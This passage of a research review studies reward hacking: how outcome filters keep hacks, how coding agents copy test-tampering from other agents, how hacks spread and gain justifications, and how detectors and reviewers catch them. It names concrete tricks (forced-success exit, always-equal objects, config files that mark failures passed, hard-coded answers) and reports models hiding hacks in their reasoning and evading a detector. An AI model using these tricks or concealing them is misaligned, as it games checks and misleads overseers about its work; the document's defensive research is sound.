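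Most of the discarded attempts must have been correct. Students usually give their own text a higher probability than their teachers do, and $G$ was negative for 94.25% of attempts in the Qwen3 experiment. Incorrect attempts with a positive $G$ can therefore make up at most 5.75% of all attempts, which means that at least 42.9% of all attempts were correct but dropped by the rule. Most of the remaining attempts were incorrect, so the student learned largely by moving away from its failures.

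### What a hackable check does to this filter

The rule relies on $R$ being the true reward. If $R$ is only a proxy, such as whether the tests pass, nothing changes for honest attempts, but a hack gets $R = 1$ instead of $0$. This changes the sign of $2R-1$, which reverses the filter's decision.

| Teacher's score for the hack | Sound check ($R=0$) | Hackable check ($R=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Dropped | Kept, and training reinforces it |
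| Negative | Kept, and training discourages it | Dropped |

If the check can be hacked, the filter keeps the teacher's scores for a hack only when they encourage it. Otherwise it drops the whole attempt, so even a heavy penalty on the exact tokens that rewrite the test file has no effect.

Filtering with a hackable check can increase hacking even if the teacher is honest. Suppose a student's 100 attempts consist of 5 hacks, 57 honest successes and 38 honest failures, and $G$ is negative for all of them, as it was for most attempts in Gan and colleagues' experiments. The check drops the hacks and the honest successes, so training discourages only the 38 failures. If hacks and honest successes replace the failures in proportion, the hacking rate rises from 5% towards 5/62, or about 8%. Outcome filtering produced the same contamination rate from a teacher with these results, although here the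 teacher scored every hack as something to avoid.

If the check had been sound, the filter would have kept the five hacks in the training data, and the student would have been trained to avoid them along with the failures. Gan and colleagues' mathematics tasks have a nearly sound check, because it compares the final answer with a known one and the student has no test file to edit. That protection is missing when an agent can change its own tests. A teacher that hacks more than its student would make the problem worse, because its positive scores for hacks would pass the filter.

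## Copying hacks from other agents at run time

All the routes described so far change a student's weights. An AI agent can also pick up a hack without training, by reading another agent's code, plan or notes and reusing the method on its own task. The influence lasts only while the text stays in the agent's context, unless someone saves the text or trains a model on it.

### Source agents and clean targets

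Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested whether a hack that one agent learned in training would spread to agents without that training. The researchers, from Meta and Duke University, made their hacking *source agents* in three steps:

1. They continued a model's pretraining on about 47,000 synthetic documents about programming tests. The documents mentioned ways to tamper with the tests and described them as misaligned.
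2. They gave the model ordinary instruction tuning, leaving out any conversation that mentioned the tampering.
3. They trained it by RL for 500 steps on hard programming problems, using tests that it could tamper with.

The prompt used during RL included nothing about hacking, but the models learned to tamper with the evaluation. Two of them, built on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B, became the sources.

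The *target agents* used fourteen models that had not been through this process. Before each of 163 new problems, a target saw 3, 5 or 10 of a source's submissions to other problems, with a note that all of them had passed the automated grader. The target's instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited hacking. The table shows the share of a target's submissions that were hacks after it saw 10 examples. A submission counted as a hack only if its code tampered with the evaluation and failed an honest check.

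| Target | Qwen source | Gemma source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Three examples from the Qwen source were enough to make Claude Opus 4.7 hack in 51.5% of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 69.1%. Both models are much stronger than the one they copied.

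The Qwen source usually put its tampering in an extra file that looked like a reusable testing tool, while the Gemma source usually wrote a bare command with no obvious connection to the problem. Hu and colleagues think this is why targets copied the Qwen source more.

Sources trained only on the documents or only with RL rarely produced hacks for others to copy, and their targets hacked in at most 2.1% of submissions. But an ordinary Gemma model prompted to hack spread hacking about as well as the source that had both kinds of training, so the spread depended on the shared code containing a hack, regardless of why the source wrote it.

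### What a low rate means

GPT-5.5's 0.4% could reflect either restraint or lack of skill because, as Hu and colleagues point out, a target must be both willing to use a hack and able to implement it. A target that solves the problem honestly also isn't counted as hacking.

Further experiments help separate these explanations. When a target's first attempt failed, the researchers showed it the test output and let it try again for up to eight rounds. After seeing 10 examples from the Qwen source, GPT-5.5 hacked in 24.9% of the problems it had failed at first, though this rate varied considerably between runs. It evidently could use the trick, and became more likely to do so after an honest attempt had failed.

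Llama-3.3-70B seems to have had a different limitation. It never copied the Qwen source's hack from 10 code examples, but it hacked on 16.0% of problems when given a written plan from the same source, so it could write the hack once it had instructions.

### Plans and shared memory

The source agents had trained only as coders, but their hacking carried over when Hu and colleagues used them as planners. About 72% of the Qwen source's plans told the coder to hack, nearly always openly. For the Gemma source, the figure was 31%, and about a third of those plans disguised the hack as a legitimate step.

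All thirteen coders that worked from the Qwen source's plans sometimes hacked. With one attempt per problem, their rates ranged from 0.2% for Claude Opus 5 to 16.0% for Llama-3.3-70B, while coders working from a clean planner's plans never hacked. When the planner could revise its plan after each failure, for up to 16 attempts, Llama hacked on 40.9% of problems. A filter that looks for copied code would miss hacks passed on this way, because the coder gets the idea for the hack from the plan.

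Shared memory gave similar results. In each of 12 rounds, a source and a target solved the same new problem, then saved their code and its test results where the target could read them later. With the Qwen source, hacks made up 28.7% of Claude Opus 4.7's submissions and none of GPT-5.5's.

An agent's record of past successes can also mislead it without a hacking teammate. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, wrote 40 test cases in which an agent's stored experience favoured a shortcut. In one, a user had been shot, and a medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breaths. Leading models of the time chose what had scored well over what the user needed in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without the memory. The researchers wrote these memories to make the shortcut tempting, so the rate is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

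*TAME* (2026) explains how such memories could arise on their own. If an agent saves whatever strategies succeeded, it applies outcome filtering to its notes instead of to training data. Its memory gradually fills with high-scoring shortcuts, which it then retrieves for later tasks.

### Hacks that outlast their source

To see whether hacks would persist without the source, Hu and colleagues built chains of six agents that all used the same model. The first agent saw the source's submissions. Each later agent saw only the previous agent's submissions that had passed the tests, including any hacks.

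On the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks. The researchers then kept only problems that the model solved honestly in at most half of its attempts. Hacks persisted in several chains on these problems and became more common in Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains from the Gemma source.

As the chains went on, Gemini's agents also increasingly put the tampering inside otherwise normal code and added comments defending it. Claude Opus 4.8 rated the comments from 0 (no justification) to 5 (plausibly convincing to a careful engineer). Both the share of hacks with a justification and their average rating rose along the chains.

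Hu and colleagues then used the sixth Gemini agent as a new source. Given 10 of its submissions, Qwen3-235B hacked 87.1% of the time, compared with 15.6% when given examples from the original Gemma source. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 14.7% to 83.2%, but GPT-5.5's reached only 1.4%. If agents copy hacks that come with a justification more readily than those without one, the justified versions will gradually replace the others, even if no agent intends to persuade.

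### When hacks spread and when they die out

Hu and colleagues proved a theorem about when a rare hack spreads along such a chain. Let $x_t$ be the share of hacks among the passing submissions of agent $t$, which is the contamination rate of the work it hands on. The next agent reads $k$ of these submissions before each attempt. Its behaviour depends on two probabilities:

- $\theta_1$ is the probability that it writes a hack after reading exactly one hack among the $k$ examples.
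- $u_0$ is the probability that it passes the tests after reading no hacks.

When hacks are rare, the agent sees one with probability of about $kx_t$, so it writes a hack with probability of about $k\theta_1x_t$. It passes without a hack with probability of about $u_0$. Dividing the first result by the second gives the new share:

$$x_{t+1} \approx \mathcal{R}\,x_t, \qquad \mathcal{R} = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}.$$

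Rare hacks spread if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1 and die out if it is below 1.

Suppose an agent reads five examples and, if one of them is a hack, has a 10% chance of copying it. If the agent passes 25% of its tasks without hacking, $\mathcal{R} = 5 \times 0.1 / 0.25 = 2$, and a 1% share of hacks grows to about 2% and then 4%. If the tasks are easier and it passes 80% of them, $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.625 and the share falls to about 0.6% and then 0.4%. The chance of copying a hack is the same in both cases, but the agent produces more honest solutions on easy tasks, so hacks make up a smaller share of its work.

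The theorem assumes that agents never hack without an example, draw their examples at random and respond in the same way at every step. The last assumption failed in Gemini's chains because the justifications changed how Gemini responded. On hard problems with five examples, Hu and colleagues estimated $\mathcal{R}$ at 3.40 for hacks with a justification (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) and below 1 for hacks without one. Hacks without a justification could still start a chain, because the theorem applies only when hacks are rare and the source supplied many.

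The formula did well in a test where the researchers diluted the work that Gemini's agents handed on with known honest solutions. They used it to predict that hacks would stop spreading once the added solutions made up about 53% of the candidates. Hacks spread when the researchers added no honest solutions, persisted at 36% and declined at 53%. At 69%, hacks had disappeared by the third agent.

Honest alternatives also reduced hacking when a model had to combine four agents' solutions into one. When the source's solution had passed the tests and no clean agent's had, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted a hack in 42.7% of cases with the Gemma source. When at least one clean solution had also passed, it never submitted a hack. But teams may lose this protection depending on how they divide work. Several models that assigned tasks to other agents chose the hacking source more often than they chose a clean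 version of the same model, even when they saw only past submissions and test results.

### What code review prevented

A reviewer can stop hacks from spreading by checking each submission before other agents see it. If it accepts a share $a_H$ of hacks and a share $a_N$ of other passing work, the factor becomes

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{gate}} = \mathcal{R}\,\frac{a_H}{a_N}.$$

Wrongly rejecting honest work therefore helps hacks spread. With $\mathcal{R}$ at 3.40, a reviewer that accepts 20% of hacks and 80% of honest work lowers the factor to 0.85, so rare hacks die out. If it accepts 20% of hacks but only 50% of honest work, the factor is 1.36 and rare hacks spread.

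Hu and colleagues asked coders working from the Qwen source's plans to check whether their own solutions were genuine. This reduced hacking in every model they tested, but most still hacked sometimes. One reason may be that models judge their own actions too leniently. After RL under a prompt that condemned hacking, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B still recognized tampering as a hack in general questions, but when asked about doing it itself, it often argued that the tampering prevented hacking.

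Separate reviewers blocked most hacks. Most reviewers did worse when told that the submission had passed all its tests, even though every hack they review will have passed. When the planner and coder received the reviewers' objections and tried again, every reviewer reduced the number of hacks in the final work, and several reduced it to zero or nearly zero. But even these reviewers rejected some solutions that the researchers had confirmed by hand were genuine.

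### What happens after a cheat is rejected

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents whose instructions prohibited hacking, unlike those of Hu and colleagues' targets. Its 17 preregistered experiments included 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. In the main experiments, each programming problem had one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. An agent could submit honest code that failed, report the fault, or cheat to pass.

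Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) still cheated.

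Vaid offers two explanations, and there is evidence for both. One is that agents take acceptance as permission. When lone agents were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing any example. The other is that agents learn a working method from the record, even if someone has rejected the cheat. An anonymous snippet of cheating code, with no sign of approval, raised cheating among lone agents from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. A system could hide rejected cheats from other agents, but Vaid did not test this.

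The timing of a warning also matters. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted. *Mind Viruses* (2026) likewise found that ideas and goals that can spread through messages between agents did not spread among agents warned about them in advance.

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where its record contained an accepted cheat. Every OpenAI model in the study cheated more after seeing one. Hu and colleagues had found nearly the opposite, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying most and GPT-5.5 hardly at all. The two studies tested different model versions, and only Vaid's agents were explicitly told not to cheat and invited to report the problem, so neither ranking shows which company's models are safer in general.

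### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also tested whether one cheat could spread through a larger group. In each of 12 networks of 256 agents, every agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code.

Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents with none. On the first problem, the overall cheating rate rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the rate in that later round was 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

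Seeing an accepted cheat on one problem made agents more likely to cheat on the next, but with fixed weights, this effect mostly disappeared when the conversation ended. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem where the record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record both times. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%.

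### From shared work to training data

Training could make that influence permanent, because developers already train models on the work of agent teams. *AgentArk* (2026) trains a single model on successful reasoning traces from several agents. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), copies of one model work as a team, the same model ranks their results, and the best traces become supervised fine-tuning data for its next version. If a copied hack makes a result look better to the model ranking it, the hack could end up in that training data.

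What the next model learns would depend on how much context the developer keeps. Lee and colleagues exclude text that the model only read, such as tool outputs, from the loss. A student trained this way on a copied hack would learn to write the hack but not the example that prompted it. If the teammate's example stayed in the context, the student might learn to copy hacks that appear there, whereas removing it would teach the student to hack without an example. Researchers found a related effect in the perfect-labels experiment when they deleted the prompt that had made the teacher think about tests.

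Researchers have measured most parts of this loop separately, but not the whole:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An agent learns to hack through RL | Hu and colleagues measured this |
| Other agents copy the hack at run time | Hu and colleagues and Vaid measured this |
| Hacks remain after a filter keeps only passing work | Khalifa and colleagues measured this in one teacher's traces, and Hu and colleagues in code passed between agents |
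| Developers train a model on a team's traces | Lee and colleagues and *AgentArk* did this to improve performance |
| RL amplifies hacks that a student learned from traces | Khalifa and colleagues measured this with one teacher |
| Hacks copied within a team make the next model hack more | Not yet measured |

Vaid calls it an open problem whether an accepted cheat that enters a shared memory or training set causes lasting misalignment.

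The missing step may matter because a single round of copying could turn a small contamination rate into a much more harmful one. If a team's shared code started at Countdown-Code's contamination rate of 1.2% and hacks spread by the factor of 3.40 estimated for Gemini, about 4% of the next agent's passing work would be hacks. That is close to the 5% dose after which one small Llama model reached a hacking rate of 80% under RL. This rough calculation is only an illustration, since the two figures come from different models and tasks.

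## Finding and removing flawed demonstrations

A developer can search a teacher's traces for hacks before training a student on them. The easiest checks to run cover only whether the work passed. Others cover which files changed, what the code does, how the teacher reasoned, or how one trace compares with the rest of the dataset.

### Outcomes and hidden tests

*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a recent use of filtering by score. To train a model small enough to run on a user's device, the developers collected traces from several RL runs of a larger teacher, Muse Spark, and kept those whose reward exceeded a threshold. They then removed malformed traces and any that revealed the teacher's identity. Like any outcome filter, the threshold keeps hacks that score above it, and the format checks don't remove hacks that are well formed. The developers also favoured traces from later in each RL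 run, which could add hacks if the teacher hacked more as RL went on, as most students did in Countdown-Code.

Tests that the teacher never sees are a better outcome check. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems with tests they could read and edit. It held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. A program that hard-codes the visible answers should fail the hidden tests.

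This worked for outright hacks on problems with sound tests, with one exception. Google's Gemini CLI edited the test script but had also solved the problem, so its program passed all the tests. This is not a hack by the definition used so far, because the agent did the task. It is still a bad demonstration, because a student would learn to edit the tests.

Hidden tests also misclassify some honest attempts and some hacks. Some honest attempts passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one because they were too slow or missed an unusual case. In three other cases, Anthropic's Claude Code wrote a shortcut that passed both sets of tests without solving the general problem.

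### Changes to protected files

Comparing the returned files with the originals is enough to find hacks in Countdown-Code if the comparison covers both the puzzle and the checker. In other environments, a teacher can hack without changing any existing file, for example by adding a configuration file that changes how the tests run or by having its solution end the test program early.

File comparison can also raise false alarms. Gemini deleted the test script in six of Gabor and colleagues' runs, but its solution was correct every time. The researchers think it had learned to clean up test files after finishing. A developer might drop these traces anyway, but counting them as hacks would overstate how often the teacher cheats.

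### Confirmation with two evaluators

Hu and colleagues needed a reliable way to count hacks in their study of agents that copy one another. They ran every program $s$ through two evaluators and a scanner. The weak evaluator was pytest, a standard testing tool, which loads the agent's own files and is therefore open to tampering. The strict one called the agent's function in a separate process and compared the text of its answer with the expected text. The scanner, $D(s)$, listed any of three known tricks it found in the code:

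- ending the test program early with a signal that means success;
- returning an object that counts as equal to anything;
- adding a configuration file that reports failed tests as passed.

None of these tricks works on the strict evaluator. A program counts as a confirmed hack only if

$$D(s) \neq \emptyset, \qquad E_{\text{weak}}(s) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad E_{\text{strict}}(s) = 0.$$

Dropping any one condition would let in something else:

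| Condition removed | What the rule would wrongly count |
|---|---|
| The scanner finds a known trick | Programs that fail the strict evaluator for an unrelated reason |
| The weak evaluator passes the program | Tampering that did not earn the reward |
| The strict evaluator fails the program | Correct programs that contain unnecessary tampering code |

Hu and colleagues checked the rule by reading 400 randomly chosen programs that it had labelled as hacks. All 400 were hacks, so probably fewer than 1% of the programs it labels this way are mislabelled. They did not check a sample of the programs it had cleared, so the number of missed hacks is unknown.

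The scanner misses any trick outside its list of three, including memorizing the answers. The strict evaluator misses memorized answers too, because it uses the same test inputs as the weak one. Most of the programs from the trained Qwen models that passed the strict evaluator had hard-coded the answers. Giving the strict evaluator new inputs would catch these programs. A developer could also read the programs that the scanner doesn't flag but that pass the weak evaluator and fail the strict one, since a new kind of tampering would show up among them.

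The rule for choosing demonstrations should also differ from the rule for counting hacks. Counting a trace as a hack only when it meets all three conditions avoids false positives, but a training filter with the same rule would keep a correct program that contains tampering code. The filter can be stricter and drop any trace in which the scanner finds a trick or the two evaluators disagree. This will remove some legitimate traces, but that usually does less harm than teaching the trick.

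### Labelling attempts as well as successes

A scanner finds only the hacks its designers listed. A trained detector can recognize a wider range, but what it learns depends on its labels. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides 173,561 labelled traces of Qwen3-8B working on competition programming problems for up to three turns. The model could edit the tests in some traces and only its own program in others. Most prompts included an instruction to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", so about a fifth of the traces contain a hack.

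Each trace has two labels. One records whether the final files show an attempted shortcut, such as weakened tests or memorized answers. The other records whether the attempt succeeded, meaning the program passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones.

The distinction matters because a model that deletes one failing test may still fail another. If only successful hacks are labeled as hacks, that trace counts as clean, and the detector learns to ignore the deletion. Jiang and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hack higher than a randomly chosen clean trace for the same problem. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On problems with editable tests, detectors trained on labels for successful hacks had AUCs between 0.13 and 0.65 at recognizing attempts, so several were worse than guessing. Detectors of the same designs trained on labels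 for attempts had AUCs of at least 0.94.

Attempted hacks also give a detector more varied examples than successful hacks alone. The test set for editable problems contained 2,478 attempts on 155 problems, but only 333 successes on 20 problems, three of which accounted for 80% of the successes. The added variety is useful even if the developer later uses an outcome filter to remove the failed attempts.

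The labels look reliable. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged 136,900 of the traces, and a person who had not seen its verdicts agreed with the final labels on 97.0% of a sample of 305. The remaining traces had failed without changing the tests, and a rule marked them all as clean. The researchers checked 901 of those and found five hacks.

The best detector combined simple features of the final files with the internal activations that Qwen3-8B produced while writing. Its AUC was 0.997. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of clean traces, it caught 99.3% of hacks, compared with 74.6% for the file features alone.

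In a smaller test closer to ordinary distillation, Jiang and colleagues locked the test file and removed the encouragement to cheat, and only 37 of 4,000 traces (0.9%) contained a hack. Detectors trained on the original data wrongly flagged at most 0.4% of the honest traces but caught only 70 to 87% of the hacks. The sample is small, but the drop suggests that a detector's accuracy on a dataset full of hacks can overstate its accuracy on one with few.

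Developers who distill a commercial model cannot see its activations, so they cannot use a detector that reads them. One version of the detector avoids this problem by passing the finished files through Qwen3-8B. It did about as well, but it would need testing on other teachers' work. The labels also describe only the final files. If a teacher hard-codes the answers and then solves the problem properly, the trace counts as clean, but SFT on the whole trace would also teach the abandoned hack. In Gabor and colleagues' tests, Claude Code often tried a legitimate solution after hard-coding some answers.

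### Language models as judges

A developer who has only the teacher's text can ask another language model to check it for flaws. Khalifa and colleagues used gpt-5-nano for this in their experiments on programming problems, and gave it both the visible and hidden tests.

A judge can distinguish a hack from an ordinary bug, which hidden tests alone cannot do. One student had to calculate the total time a game character stays poisoned after several attacks. Its program handled overlapping attacks incorrectly but passed the visible tests because none of them included overlaps. It would fail a hidden test with overlaps, as a hack would, but nothing in the code suggests an attempt to exploit the tests.

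The judge's agreement with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. For one model's LeetCode solutions, the judge and the annotators agreed 96% of the time, but kappa was only 0.60. The formula implies that they would have agreed about 90% of the time by chance, because nearly all the solutions were clean. The same thing would happen in a distillation dataset with 1% hacks, where a judge that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

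*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) compared six inexpensive models as judges on 5,021 responses from six public datasets. The best, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUC of 0.962 and wrongly flagged 3.5% of clean responses, compared with 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 Nano correctly judged only 57.8% of examples involving tampering with the reward code, but 85.6% of those involving memorized answers and similar tricks. Khalifa and colleagues used GPT-5 Nano mainly to detect memorized answers and gave it hidden tests to work with, so their results are probably better than its overall performance suggests.

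On two datasets of long traces, in which agents used tools over many turns, the four strongest judges with complete results caught a share of hacks 25 to 28 percentage points lower than on the other datasets. The datasets differ in many ways, so length may not be the cause. Still, these two resemble the agent traces that developers now use for distillation.

### Reading the reasoning

Checks on code miss traces like those in the perfect-labels experiment, where the answer is honest but the teacher's reasoning leans towards a hack. A judge that reads the reasoning can catch them, but it will miss hacks that the reasoning doesn't mention.

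Hu and colleagues measured how often that happens. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the reasoning with the code in confirmed hacks from four models that had learned to hack through RL. The reasoning omitted the hack or presented it as legitimate in about 30% of cases for the two Qwen models, and in nearly all cases for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Nothing in the training had rewarded concealment. When the prompt prohibited hacking, the Qwen models also hid or disguised nearly all of their hacks.

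Seeing the reasoning can make a judge less accurate. When Quan and colleagues removed the reasoning from the traces, the AUC of the small Qwen3.5-4B rose from 0.779 to 0.849, while that of Qwen Flash fell from 0.977 to 0.950. A developer should therefore test a judge with and without the reasoning before relying on it. Some commercial teachers provide only a summary of their reasoning, as o4-mini did for Countdown-Code, so a judge has less evidence to examine.

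### Comparing traces with one another

Some hacks are noticeable only when compared with honest work. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a set of 517 coding conversations, 249 of which contain no hacks. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations and software engineers checked them. In one, the user wants faster code, and the assistant changes the time limit instead of improving the program.

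GPT-5.2's F1 score, which penalizes both missed hacks and false alarms, rose from 45% when it judged conversations one at a time to 63% when it judged them in groups. Models also did better when more of the group was clean, which is encouraging because most real datasets are mostly clean. They still had more trouble with hacks that depend on the meaning of the task than with hacks that leave a recognizable pattern in the code, while people did well on both.

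A developer can also look for tasks that no program could pass without cheating. Gabor and colleagues found nine problems whose tests contradicted the problem statement or rejected valid answers. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers on four of those nine and on one of the other 145. Claude Code did so on three of the nine and three of the others. Removing such problems before collecting traces would prevent many hacks without the developer having to detect them. The developer could keep a few to test how readily a teacher model cheats.

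### Separating clean from hacking reward

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, looked for hacks in what a model seems to be pursuing. Their method needs responses from the model before and after RL. It trains a reward function $R$ to pick out the later model's response $\tau_i$ from a set that also contains several by the earlier model:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(\tau_j)}}.$$

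If the later model writes longer answers, for example, $R$ learns to reward length. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, then splits $R$ into many small features that add up to the total. The researchers compared each feature's contribution on known hacks with its normal contribution. Features that raised the reward on hacks, and did so by more than two standard deviations above normal, went into the hacking part:

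$$R = R_{\text{clean}} + R_{\text{hack}}.$$

For a model that had learned to write overlong answers, this picked out 22 features, in groups such as restatement, needless caveats and padded lists. Detecting hacks by the size of $R_{\text{hack}}$ gave AUCs of 0.86 to 0.91 in three settings, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the original proxy reward.

Beigi and colleagues also used the split to select demonstrations. They sampled several answers to each prompt, chose the one with the highest clean reward minus a penalty for hacking reward, and discarded it if its hacking reward was too high. They fine-tuned a model that had become too cautious on the remaining answers, which cut its refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 11.5%.

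The method needs 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacks, so it cannot start from a kind of hack nobody has noticed. It also needs an earlier version of the teacher, which customers of a commercial model do not have. The hacks in these experiments were long-windedness, excessive caution and exploitation of an artificial reward. Whether the split would isolate test tampering is untested.

### What an imperfect filter leaves behind

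In Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues could check every trace exactly. The student trained without any hacked demonstrations reached a true reward of about 0.78 during RL, the highest of any remedy they tried. Most developers won't be able to check traces exactly and will have to use a detector that makes mistakes.

Suppose a dataset of 15,600 traces contains 187 hacks, about as many as theirs did. A detector that catches 95% of hacks and wrongly flags 2% of clean traces removes 178 hacks and 308 clean traces. About 9 hacks remain among 15,114 traces, a contamination rate of 0.06%. The table compares this with some alternatives.

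| Filter | Hacks left | Contamination rate | Clean traces lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 187 | 1.20% | 0 |
| Catches 70% of hacks, flags 2% of clean traces | 56 | 0.37% | 308 |
| Catches 95%, flags 2% | 9 | 0.06% | 308 |
| Two of the 95% detectors with independent errors | 0.5 | 0.003% | 610 |

The 70% row is realistic for agent traces, given the results from Quan and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues. Most of the traces that the 95% detector flags (308 of 486) are clean, because clean traces are much more common than hacked ones. A person who read all the flagged traces could restore the clean ones.

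The protection this gives depends on the RL that follows. If the student hacks at the rate in its data, a step with 256 attempts would contain about 0.16 hacks after the 95% filter, compared with 3 before it. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, exploits took hold only at counts well above this lower figure. Under the waiting-time formula given earlier, hacking would need about 19 times as long to take over. But with 5,000 attempts per step, each step would again contain about 3 hacks.

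This calculation assumes that the detector is equally likely to miss every hack. Suppose instead that 178 of the hacks rewrite the checker and the other 9 all use one other trick, which the detector never recognizes. The detector still catches 95% of the hacks, but the student now starts with that one trick at a rate of 0.06%, compared with about 0.007% for each trick if the 9 remaining hacks had all been different. RL would then amplify the shared trick about nine times as fast.

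The two-detector filter also depends on the detectors missing different hacks. The estimate that it leaves half a hack assumes that the second detector catches 95% of the hacks the first one missed. If both miss the same hacks, all 9 remain and the developer still loses extra clean traces. A detector that reads code and one that runs hidden tests are more likely to miss different hacks than two language models with similar prompts.

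A teacher may have learned to use tricks that a detector misses. Jiang and colleagues penalized a model during RL whenever a detector based on word patterns flagged its work. By step 240, the model had largely stopped writing the telltale comments, and the detector rated 339 of 344 hacks as probably clean. If a developer trained a teacher against a detector, filtering the teacher's traces with the same detector would remove few of the remaining hacks.

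Reading a random sample would probably not reveal the 9 missed hacks either, since a sample of 300 traces has a 17% chance of including one. Grouping traces by the commands and files they use, then reading a few from each group, would improve the odds of finding one. Because the missed hacks are similar, a reader who finds one can then find the other eight by searching for the same trick.

Even perfect deletion removes only the hacks themselves. It may leave the broader tendency behind, as it did with blackmail and censorship.

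### Weighting demonstrations by confidence

Deleting a demonstration requires a yes-or-no decision, even when it is unclear whether the demonstration is flawed. Research on imitation learning offers methods that reduce the influence of doubtful demonstrations instead of deleting them.

Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, assumed that the data mix good and bad demonstrations and that people can estimate how likely some of them are to be good. A classifier extends those estimates to the rest. Let $c(x)$ be the probability that trace $x$ is good, and $\alpha$ its average over the dataset. Applied to SFT, the weighted loss is

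$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[c(x) \sum_i \log \pi_S(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right].$$

If the probabilities are right, this equals the loss on the good demonstrations alone, because multiplying the frequency of each trace by $c(x)/\alpha$ gives its frequency among the good ones. Deletion is the special case where every $c(x)$ is 0 or 1.

Down-weighting suspect traces is not automatically better than deleting them. If the 187 hacks have an average weight of 0.05 and the clean traces an average of 0.98, hacks make up about 0.06% of the total weight, the same contamination rate as after the 95% filter. Down-weighting keeps some of the value of every clean trace, including unusual ones that a filter would delete, but the student also trains a little on every hack.

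*Iris* (2026), which describes the training of a search agent, applies weights of 0 or 1 to single turns within a trace. Its developers first remove traces with faults such as repetition loops. In the rest, they leave flawed turns out of the loss, up to 10% of the teacher's turns in any trace. The loss is in effect

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t m_t \sum_{i \in \text{turn } t} \log \pi_S(x_i \mid x_{<i}), \qquad m_t \in \{0, 1\}.$$

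Masking the flawed turns could preserve a long, mostly sound trace in which the teacher tried a hack and then abandoned it. It would work less well for a hack that succeeded. Masking the turn that edits the tests stops the student from imitating the edit, but the student would still learn to continue from the edited tests and report success.

### Weights from a trusted set

Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022) avoided the need for confidence estimates in *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*. The developer supplies a small set of trusted demonstrations and a larger set of mixed quality. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability $d$ that an example comes from the trusted set. Each example in the mixed set then gets the weight

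$$w = \frac{1}{1-d},$$

while the trusted examples have their own term in the loss. An example that looks trustworthy, with $d = 0.9$, gets a weight of 10, and one with $d = 0.1$ gets 1.1. A suspicious example therefore never disappears completely. If every hack in the 15,600 traces had $d = 0.1$ and every clean trace $d = 0.9$, the effective contamination rate would fall from 1.2% to about 0.13%, so deletion would be the better choice for hacks that a detector can identify this clearly.

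The method assumes that the trusted set is free of hacks and that bad demonstrations look different from good ones. The first assumption fails if a developer builds the trusted set by keeping whatever passes the tests, because hacks can pass them too. The second fails when a hack is hidden in otherwise normal code, like the hacks Gemini's agents wrote more and more often as they copied one another.

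### Rewards learned from ranked demonstrations

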